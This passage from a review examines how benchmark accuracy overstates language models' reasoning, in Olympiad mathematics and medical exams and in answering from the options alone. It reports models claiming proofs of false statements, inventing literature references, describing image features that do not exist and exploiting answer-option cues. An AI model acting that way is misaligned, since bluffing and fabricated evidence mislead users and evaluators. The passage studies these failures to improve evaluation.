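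However, the limit can't explain the largest falls. Grok 3 mini answered 70.2% of the relation questions correctly, so it clearly finished most of them, but its reasoning failed on nearly all of them.

### Olympiad answers checked by people

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a large fall in accuracy when people judged the reasoning. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 free-response problems with a definite answer. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with contest experience reviewed the solutions in three rounds, with a different person in each. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

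The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. The table shows the results by source. The numbers of sound solutions are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Sound solutions | Soundness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 54% |
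| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Online collection of school Olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 30 | 58% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50% |

Even without options, models can make an informed guess, for example by working out a few small cases and assuming the pattern continues. The reviewers had a separate category for such solutions, alongside categories for circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation mistakes and other logical errors.

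None of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems came with sound reasoning. With so few answers, we would still see this result about 5% of the time if the true soundness rate were 20%. It is good evidence that these models rarely proved their IMO answers, but it doesn't show that they never could.

IneqMath also tested the same two models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each answered 49.5% of its 200 inequality problems correctly, but their justified accuracy was 5.0% and 2.0%. Their soundness rates were therefore 10% and 4%, compared with 50% for the two together on MathOlympiadEval. The two tests used different problems, graders and rules for passing, so a soundness rate describes a model's performance on a particular test rather than the model in general.

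### Small models on easier questions

Models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning on problems outside the Olympiads. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2, and reports 12. The answer is correct only because the model made two errors that cancel out: it used 20% instead of 15%, and it miscalculated 80 × 0.2, which is 16.

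Advani tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which have seven or eight billion parameters each. The questions came from the benchmarks ARC (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Three larger language models graded every reasoning step as correct (1 point), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Reasoning counted as flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8.

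By this standard, 50% of Mistral's correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. The average across the three models was 51% on ARC, 55% on GSM8K and 68% on HotpotQA. ARC, the only multiple-choice benchmark of the three, had the lowest rate, but the benchmarks' subjects differ too much to attribute this to the format.

Averaging the step scores makes the standard depend on a solution's length. One wrong step in four gives 0.75, which fails, while one in five gives 0.8, which passes. A ten-step solution can pass with two completely wrong steps, even if its conclusion depends on them. Such a solution would fail in MathOlympiadEval, which requires every step to be correct.

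A model's overall ability may also affect how well it can repair its own reasoning. Asking the small models to critique their work made that work slightly worse on average. On the 40 IneqMath problems mentioned above, one round of self-critique raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's justified accuracy from 43% to 48%. The gain was only two problems, so the contrast with the small models is weak evidence at best.

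### Engineering problems with newer models

Researchers have since tested much stronger models, though mostly on free-response questions and proofs. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a free-response benchmark of engineering problems, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor. Each of its 150 templates is a short program that picks realistic numbers, generates a problem and calculates every intermediate value in a reference solution. The October 2026 version tests eleven models from 2025 and 2026, each on 15 problems per template.

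Their final-answer scores ranged from 80.8% to 98.8%, with half credit for partly correct answers. To look for mistakes behind the correct answers, the researchers used a program that repeats the calculations shown in a response. It flags a result that doesn't follow from the numbers next to it, such as 2.3 × 4.1 = 9.44 instead of 9.43. A domain expert reviewed 189 flags and confirmed 171 as real mistakes.

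| Model | Final-answer score | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag | Calculations checked per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost identical answer scores but very different rates of flagged arithmetic. A model that shows more calculations has more chances to make a visible mistake, which may help explain Qwen's high rate. It doesn't explain the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3, which show about the same number of calculations.

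If every flag made a solution invalid, Claude Sonnet 5's score would drop from 98.7% to about 85%, and DeepSeek's would drop by less than one point. This standard would reject solutions for last-digit errors that many engineers would forgive, but it would miss errors in reasoning because the check covers only arithmetic. The false rule in the gas example, that each doubling of pressure adds 300 degrees, would pass because 27 + 300 is 327.

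To measure how much their checks miss, the researchers had experts mark the flawed steps in 300 responses from other models. The arithmetic check, together with a language model that judged the remaining steps, found only 36% of the flawed steps in responses with correct answers. The researchers also planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The automatic checks found none, and each of four language models caught at most about a third. The gap on EngTrace is therefore probably larger than the arithmetic flags suggest, but by an unknown amount.

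Wrong answers often followed a largely correct derivation. Among the four lowest-scoring models, responses with wrong answers still contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate values in the reference solution. Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models attributed most to calculation mistakes rather than a wrong formula or setup. Scoring only the final answer therefore hides sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning.

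### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

Sheng and colleagues concluded from the models of early 2025 that larger models and longer reasoning brought only limited gains in sound reasoning. Contests that require full proofs are one way to check whether later models do better, because nearly all the credit depends on the argument.

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) consists of six such problems. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), each model attempted every problem from the 2025 contest four times. Judges graded the written proofs without seeing the models' private working, and in the first round they did not know which model had written which proof. The best model released before the contest scored just under 5%.

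Results improved within months, but models still scored far lower on proofs than on final answers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four 2025 contests that ask only for a final answer. On the proofs of the 2025 IMO, the top models scored just under 40%. Two human judges graded each proof and gave partial credit.

By spring 2026, the best models could get almost full marks on the USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on the same project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on that year's contest. A panel of language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students, the official graders gave a system built on a DeepSeek model 86%, enough to place among the top three human participants.

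Other models released around the same time did much worse on proofs. The table also includes a test called BrokenArXiv, described below.

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
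| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The first two columns cover different problems, so the difference between them does not measure a fall from answer accuracy to justified accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored higher on proofs than on final answers, which would be impossible if both scores came from the same responses. The same caution applies to the 2025 results.

Final-answer scores were a poor guide to which of the models could write a valid proof. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 4 points apart on final answers but 48 points apart on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat GPT-5.4 on final answers but trailed it by 21 points on proofs. The researchers point out that the USAMO, with only six problems, can't rank models precisely, but a 48-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

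BrokenArXiv tests what models do when no valid proof exists. The researchers took results from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.4 failed on 62% of these statements by claiming to have a proof, although it scored 95.2% on the USAMO. GPT-5.5 failed on 28%, so this weakness was shrinking too, but even the best model of spring 2026 often wrote an invalid argument when asked to prove a false statement.

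## Correct choices with faulty explanations in medical questions

Medical reasoning can rarely be checked step by step against fixed rules, as a mathematical argument can. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Readiness* that mathematics has unambiguous answers and formal logic, while medical reasoning has to cope with ambiguity and missing information. Deciding whether symptoms and scan findings support a diagnosis takes judgment, so researchers need experts to assess the explanations.

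Many medical questions also include an image, which a model can misread and still answer correctly. One question in Japan's 2025 board exam for radiologists showed scans of a pregnant woman with a mass in her left ovary. The mass was a benign cyst, but a nodule on its wall looked like cancer. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) gave the question to four models, and all four chose the correct diagnosis. However, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the mass on the wrong side. Only Gemini 3 Pro examined the nodule in detail and explained why cancer was unlikely.

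Such mistakes matter because a doctor with a real patient has no answer key and must judge a suggested diagnosis partly by its explanation. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of physicians' views on AI-assisted diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most participants working on the case had missed, but it couldn't support the diagnosis with evidence. The researchers concluded that physicians are unlikely to accept such answers when the risks are high. A convincing but false explanation may do more harm, because a doctor could act on a finding the patient doesn't have.

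### GPT-4V on image questions

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how often correct answers came with flawed explanations. They tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge, a quiz with five options per question. The prompt asked the model to describe the image, then give the relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step and answer.

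Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and then graded GPT-4V's responses, with the journal's answer and explanation for reference. They rated each of the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V chose the correct option on 81.6% of the questions. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which was not significantly different from GPT-4V's score, and 95.2% when they could look things up. But they found flaws in 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct responses. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of these responses, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%, and some responses had flaws in more than one part.

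The soundness rate was therefore 64.5%. Multiplying this by the 81.6% accuracy gives an implied justified accuracy of about 53%, which is calculated here from the published figures. This is 29 points below the original accuracy, and blind guessing among five options could explain at most 4.6 of those points.

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. In one response, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence, but didn't recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause. In another, it gave no sound reason for ruling out Argyll Robertson pupil, an eye condition that shares a telling sign with the correct diagnosis but has a very different cause. The second flaw is more serious because the evidence fits both conditions until one is ruled out. The 35.5% probably also includes parts that the physicians rated partially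 correct, a grade that covers minor omissions.

The grades are uncertain because only one physician graded each question. When other physicians regraded the 34 questions on general internal medicine, Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.70 for the reasoning and 0.47 for the image descriptions. Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Those who answered fewer correctly may have missed some flaws, but their specialties may also have had fewer to find.

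Explanations may be more reliable when there is no image to misread. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023), medical experts checked explanations for 50 correctly answered written questions from a Chinese medical exam and judged more than 90% of the GPT models' explanations accurate. The sample is small, and the experts judged different questions by a different standard than the physicians in the NEJM study.

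### Preference votes and error checks

A later study of GPT-4V seems to contradict the NEJM result. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, tested the model on 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a question bank that students use to prepare for the US medical licensing exam. It answered 95 correctly. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student compared its explanations with ones by AMBOSS's physicians, without knowing who had written which explanation or whether GPT-4V's answer was correct.

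| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert's explanation | Tie | Preferred GPT-4V's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (95) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong (55) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that when GPT-4V answered correctly, its explanations were nearly as good as the experts'. The raters never preferred its explanation when it answered incorrectly.

A preference vote records which of two explanations a reader likes better, not whether either contains a mistake. A reader can call a tie without noticing that one explanation puts a lesion on the wrong side, and an explanation without mistakes can lose to a fuller one. If the raters had noticed every mistake in GPT-4V's explanations and always voted against the explanations that contained them, at most 19 of the 95 explanations (20%) would be flawed. That would be well below the 35.5% in the NEJM study, but the votes don't show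 how many mistakes the raters noticed.

Yang and colleagues had the raters look for mistakes only in the wrong answers, where GPT-4V had misunderstood the image in 42 of 55 cases. For the correct answers, the raters recorded whether certain elements were present, and found an interpretation of the image in 84% and comprehensive reasoning in 79%. Neither figure shows that GPT-4V read the image correctly. By the same criterion, 51 of the 55 wrong answers also contained an interpretation of the image, though most of those interpretations were mistaken.

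Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, used preference votes to compare two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.0 and MedGuideX-9B, a much smaller model with nine billion parameters that they had trained on decision rules from clinical guidelines. They chose 30 free-response cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so the answers couldn't influence the comparison. Two physicians judged 20 cases each, including ten they both judged, for a total of 40 votes on each quality.

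| Quality of the explanation | Preferred MedGuideX | Tie | Preferred GPT-5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the evidence in the case | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| Valid reasoning | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Completeness | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| Clarity | 17 | 7 | 16 |

Answer accuracy can't show any of these differences, because both models diagnosed all of these cases correctly. Accuracy on the full benchmark would reverse the ranking, since GPT-5.0 diagnosed 55.0% of the 897 cases correctly and MedGuideX 41.4%.

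The study's headline figures leave out ties. MedGuideX won 85% of the physicians' votes on keeping to the evidence, but that is 17 of 20 votes and excludes another 20 where they saw no difference. Its large lead on completeness may partly reflect length. In one published example, MedGuideX wrote eight sentences of reasoning and GPT-5.0 wrote three.

That example also shows why a preferred explanation still needs checking. MedGuideX correctly diagnosed central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina, while GPT-5.0 got it wrong. But MedGuideX's explanation mentions minimal inflammation in the anterior chamber, at the front of the eye. According to the case description, there was none there, and doctors saw the few cells further back, in the vitreous gel. A reader comparing the two responses could easily miss this mistake, but checking the explanation against the case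 would catch it.

### Clinicians' grades for newer models

Few studies have clinicians grade the explanations that recent models give for correct answers. Researchers often use other language models instead. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, language models alone judged GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 of its correct answers on Spanish health exams, and no clinician validated their labels.

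The Japanese radiology study comes closer. Two radiologists rated how well each model described the images in 94 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model they were rating. Miki and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 or less as a low rating. GPT-5.1 received 34 low ratings but gave only 19 wrong answers. Even if all 19 wrong answers came with low-rated descriptions, at least 15 correct answers did too.

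The table shows the same calculation for the other models. The last column gives the highest possible accuracy if a correct answer counts only when its image description did not receive a low rating.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Low-rated descriptions | Correct answers with a low rating | Accuracy with an adequate description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 13 | at least 2 | at most 86% |
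| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 27 | at least 8 | at most 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 34 | at least 15 | at most 64% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy therefore falls by at least 16 points, even without counting mistakes in its medical knowledge or logic. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, with low-rated image descriptions in at most 13 of its 83 correct answers (16%). For GPT-4V, 27% had flawed image descriptions, but the exams and grading scales differ, so this is only weak evidence of progress.

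GPT-5.1 could choose correctly despite poor descriptions because it hardly needed the images. It answered 75 questions correctly with them and 73 without, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 with them and 72 without. Gu and colleagues found something similar on NEJM questions, where GPT-5 scored 80.9% with images and 67.6% without. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 still scored 37.7% from the text alone, compared with 20% for chance. Some of the correct answers the researchers examined came with descriptions of image features that didn't exist.

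Explanations can also contain false references to the medical literature. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* examined the references in 88 of GPT-5's responses to orthopaedic exam questions and found invented or misrepresented references in 7 of the 44 correct responses and 22 of the 44 wrong ones. A false reference makes a medical argument look better supported than it is, even when the argument is right.

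Estimates of how often the reasoning contains errors vary widely. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, describes a study in which a model diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95% accuracy, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of the reasoning traces it wrote before answering. If any incorrect step makes a trace invalid, at most 32% of its answers were both correct and validly reasoned, at least 63 points below its diagnostic accuracy. By contrast, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in only 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of 17 models, with rates from 1.7% to 26.7% for individual models. That study used a list of errors based on mistakes doctors make, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each study counted as an error, and in the models and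 cases.

Requiring a reason for every option exposes further mistakes. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) asked four open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, to give a one-sentence reason for each option in questions from Spain's exam for medical residents. In between 13% and 38% of their correct answers, the models rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. A language model graded the reasons by comparing them with physicians' published commentary. It judged only the options the physicians had discussed, so it may have missed unsound reasons for rejecting the others.

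### How the results compare with mathematics

In both fields, models with similar answer accuracy can differ widely in the quality of their explanations. The 29-point fall on the NEJM questions is close to the average fall on IneqMath's multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4V started from a much higher score. Its soundness rate was 65%, compared with 14% on IneqMath, and the physicians found no flaw in the explanations for most of its correct medical answers.

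A diagnosis often rests on several findings that support it separately, as in the syphilis case, so an explanation can contain an error and still give enough evidence for its conclusion, whereas one false step can ruin a proof. Counting every such explanation as invalid makes medical reasoning look worse than it is. But a grader who checks only the logic will accept a logical explanation that describes something that isn't in the image.

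Some evidence also suggests that good diagnoses and good reasoning go together. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the records of 300 patients at a South African hospital, without answer options. A jury of three language models, calibrated against expert panels, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning from 1 to 5. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by 3 points or more, so the models probably didn't often combine excellent diagnoses with terrible reasoning. However, the jury gave high reasoning scores only to explanations that closely matched the experts' own. An explanation for a wrong diagnosis was unlikely to match, so the scoring method accounts for some of the correlation.

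The experts were not always right, either. Bassett and colleagues picked the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the expert panels and asked more senior doctors to decide. Measured against the senior doctors' diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels. These cases were unusually contentious, and the senior doctors had seen both sides' diagnoses, but some explanations that looked faulty against the original reference may still have been sound. The researchers had to rely on the judgment of more experienced doctors because they could not settle these disputes by checking each step, as mathematicians can with a proof.

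## Answering from the options alone

In the Japanese radiology study, GPT-5.1 answered 73 of 94 questions correctly without seeing the images. Language models can often pick the right option without seeing the question, too. In an options-only test, the model sees the options but not the question, and has to choose one. If the options contained no clues to the answer, its score would be close to chance.

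The options for the gas question in the first section were 13.5 °C, 54 °C, 327 °C and 600 °C. The first two are half of 27 and twice 27, which suggests that the question starts at 27 °C and that something doubles. Doubling that temperature in kelvin gives 327 °C, and 600 is that result before converting back to Celsius. Someone who knows some physics can therefore choose 327 °C and work out roughly what the question was without seeing it.

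A solver can use other cues in the options without knowing any physics. If question writers tend to make the correct option longer than the rest, a program that picks the option with the most words will beat chance.

### What the score shows

A score above chance usually means that the options contain some information about which one is correct, and that the model can use it. The score alone doesn't show whether the model is using knowledge of the subject or a quirk of the wording, or whether it relies on the same information when it can see the question.

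A model can score above chance on an options-only test because it favours a particular letter. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) ran such tests on questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%. But it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of the questions. Picking letters at random in the same proportions would have scored 28.7%.

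### Sentence pairs in 2018

Researchers ran tests of this kind before today's language models existed. In a task called natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. The right answer should depend on both sentences.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large dataset based on photo captions, it chose the correct label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

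The cues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same tricks. To contradict a premise, they often added a word such as "no" or "nobody". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. The word "cat" also signaled a contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

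Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same approach on ten datasets. Their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. It did no better on the other four, so such cues are common but not inevitable. They also drew a distinction that matters for the later dispute. A model that ignores the premise may still show some understanding of language if it uses background knowledge about the world, but not if it has learned statistical quirks of the dataset.

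Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, but 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. Still, 72.7% is far better than guessing among three labels, so this model was probably using the premise too.

### Memory, comparison or a guessed question

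The 2018 classifiers had trained on thousands of examples from each dataset. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that general-purpose language models could also answer from the options alone, with only 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt. They tested four models on MMLU, the science benchmark ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher from the options alone than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 33 points, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

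The researchers then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the benchmarks. To check this, they showed the models each question with four copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Always picking the most common letter would have done at least as well as the models in every case but one, where the models were barely better. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the letters, but a model that remembered the wording of the correct answer could still recognise it in an options-only test.

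The second explanation was that some options look correct by themselves. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. If a model accepted the correct option and one other, it earned half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the full list, so they were probably comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two models scored higher with single options. People wrote the correct continuations in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the distractors, so a difference in style may have revealed the answer.

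The third explanation was that the models could work out the missing question. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options, then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly. They examined 50 ARC cases in which Llama 2 answered correctly this way. In 43 of them, one of the options could answer the question it had written, and 42% of those questions matched the original in meaning. In 50 unsuccessful cases, none of the generated questions matched. Llama 2 could sometimes recover the question, but it reached most of its correct answers without doing so.

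### TruthfulQA and the odd one out

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner, describes his work with Mark Kurzeja on a decision tree that could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without using the question. Random guessing would score about 22%.

The tree uses two rules. The first eliminates any option that implies another, since only one option can be correct. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. Two options say smoking cannabis, in different words, a third says drug use, and the fourth says the loss of innocence in children. The first two imply the third, so the rule eliminates both. The second rule picks the odd one out, which here is the loss of innocence, the correct answer. The tree applies whichever rule leaves fewer options and guesses among those. The 79.6%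 is what the tree would score if both rules were applied perfectly. When Turner had a language model apply them, the tree scored 66.6%.

TruthfulQA's designers responded with a version that has only two options per question. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the original, and takes this as a sign that the models had not been exploiting the extra options. The comparison is weak, because blind guessing also works much better with two options. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would score 75% with two options and 60% with five. Cues could add almost 15 points to the five-option score and it would still be the lower of the two.

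The new version has its own cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose from the options alone, and it reached 83% on the two-option questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% with a simple statistical model that used just six features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. According to that paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This makes sense for a benchmark about misconceptions, where the truthful reply is often "no", but a program can use the pattern without knowing any facts.

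Training a classifier on the answer options alone reveals cues that a model might not otherwise use. On MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, Qwen3-4B scored 41% after such training and 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it. The trained score is a better guide to which cues the benchmark contains, while the prompted score better shows what a model uses without special training.

### Reasoning models without the question

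Reasoning models, unlike classifiers, can write out how they reach an answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) uses that written reasoning to examine how models choose when the question is missing. The study tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning.

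All the models scored well above chance (25%) when given only the answer options. GPT-5 did best, with 55.7% on ARC. The table shows options-only accuracy for six of the other models.

| Model | ARC, answer only | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, answer only | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
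| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Written reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the answer options, and in at least 25 when they also saw the question. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its responses much longer but improved its options-only accuracy only slightly.

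On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they gave only an answer. Much of their ordinary score could therefore have come from the options alone. When they wrote out their reasoning, they scored clearly higher with the question than without it, which suggests that they were relying more on the question.

To find out how the models chose, one researcher read 180 options-only responses to ARC questions, half of them correct, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them, and the two agreed 93% of the time. They identified five strategies, and a response could use several.

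| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Living things need energy to survive |
| Ruling out a false option | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding a pattern | Three of the resources are non-renewable |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

The first four strategies use knowledge or reasoning that might reasonably earn credit on a science test. Only the last is a pure shortcut, and on ARC it was more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. On MMLU, the researchers found no clear difference.

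When a model guessed the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%. This is the strongest evidence that models can succeed by recovering the question, but it doesn't show whether the model inferred the question before choosing an option. A model might pick an option because of some cue and then write a question to fit it. That question would also match the original more often when the option was correct.

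The analysis depends on the written reasoning being faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. In one of several checks, the researchers altered options in 42 questions by duplicating the correct answer or replacing an option with nonsense. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks make the reasoning useful evidence, but as the researchers acknowledge, they can't prove that it is faithful.

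### A car engine among kitchen items

One ARC question asks which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is a reaction that releases heat. The options are:

> A) car engine
> B) refrigerator
> C) frying pan
> D) glass bottle

The correct answer is the car engine, because it burns fuel. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it without seeing the question because the other three options belong in a kitchen, a reason unrelated to chemistry.

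Balepur, Desai and Rudinger then replaced "car engine" with "gas stove". A gas stove also burns fuel, so the question still tests the same knowledge and A is still correct, but now all four items could be in a kitchen. Gemini chose the glass bottle as the outlier instead, grouping the other three as items for heating or preserving food. Changing one option had removed the cue, which fits the advice in item-writing guides to make options similar in kind. This is a single example, and the researchers did not test the method on a whole benchmark.

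The difference that makes an option stand out is sometimes the fact being tested, so looking for the odd one out is not always a shortcut. For example, another ARC question has the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. A model identified trees as the only renewable resource, predicted that the question asked for one, and chose correctly. It also identified aluminium as the only metal, but rated a question about renewable resources as more likely.

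### Newer models on a legal exam

Ovcharov's study of the Ukrainian exam shows that how many cues a benchmark seems to contain can depend on which model takes the options-only test. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of 11,990 questions eight times, seeing only the options, in random order. Ovcharov removed the questions it usually got right, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4% on these. GPT-5.6, which played no part in the selection, scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most of the weaker models scored about what they would get just by favoring certain answer letters, as they tend to do.

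The options in this exam are mostly complete statements about the law. In a question about what a child under 14 may do independently, the correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which doesn't match the wording of the law. Someone who knows the civil code can spot the difference without reading the question.

By contrast, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8%, slightly below chance, when given only the options from 1,655 Swiss law exam questions. These options are references such as "i and iii", which are meaningless without the statements in the question. The model scored 80.8% when also given the questions, so ignorance of the law doesn't explain its low score on the options alone.

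The Ukrainian questions had been public since 2024, so the stronger models may have seen them in training. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the models to reproduce it. Examiners make up the wording of distractors, so a close match suggests that the model remembers the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro closely matched the hidden distractor in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but neither did better on those questions in the options-only test. The comparison is imprecise because there were so few matches, but it gives no sign that memory explains the high scores.

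Memorization is harder to rule out with medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked 12 models to reconstruct medical exam questions from their options. The best, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8%. The researchers point out that a model might use a distinctive set of options to infer the question or to recall one it has seen.

### Whether options-only success is a flaw

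Chandak and colleagues argue that any above-chance accuracy from the options alone casts doubt on a benchmark, since the model hasn't seen the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger reply that you can't tell from the score alone whether the benchmark is flawed. Students with partial knowledge also rule out false options and guess what an examiner has in mind, and doing this well takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

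Much of the disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. If MMLU is a test of factual knowledge, a model that rejects "spiders eat grass" has shown some of that knowledge. But if the score is supposed to show that a model can reason from the details of a question to its answer, success from the options alone is a problem, however clever the strategy, because the model was never given those details.

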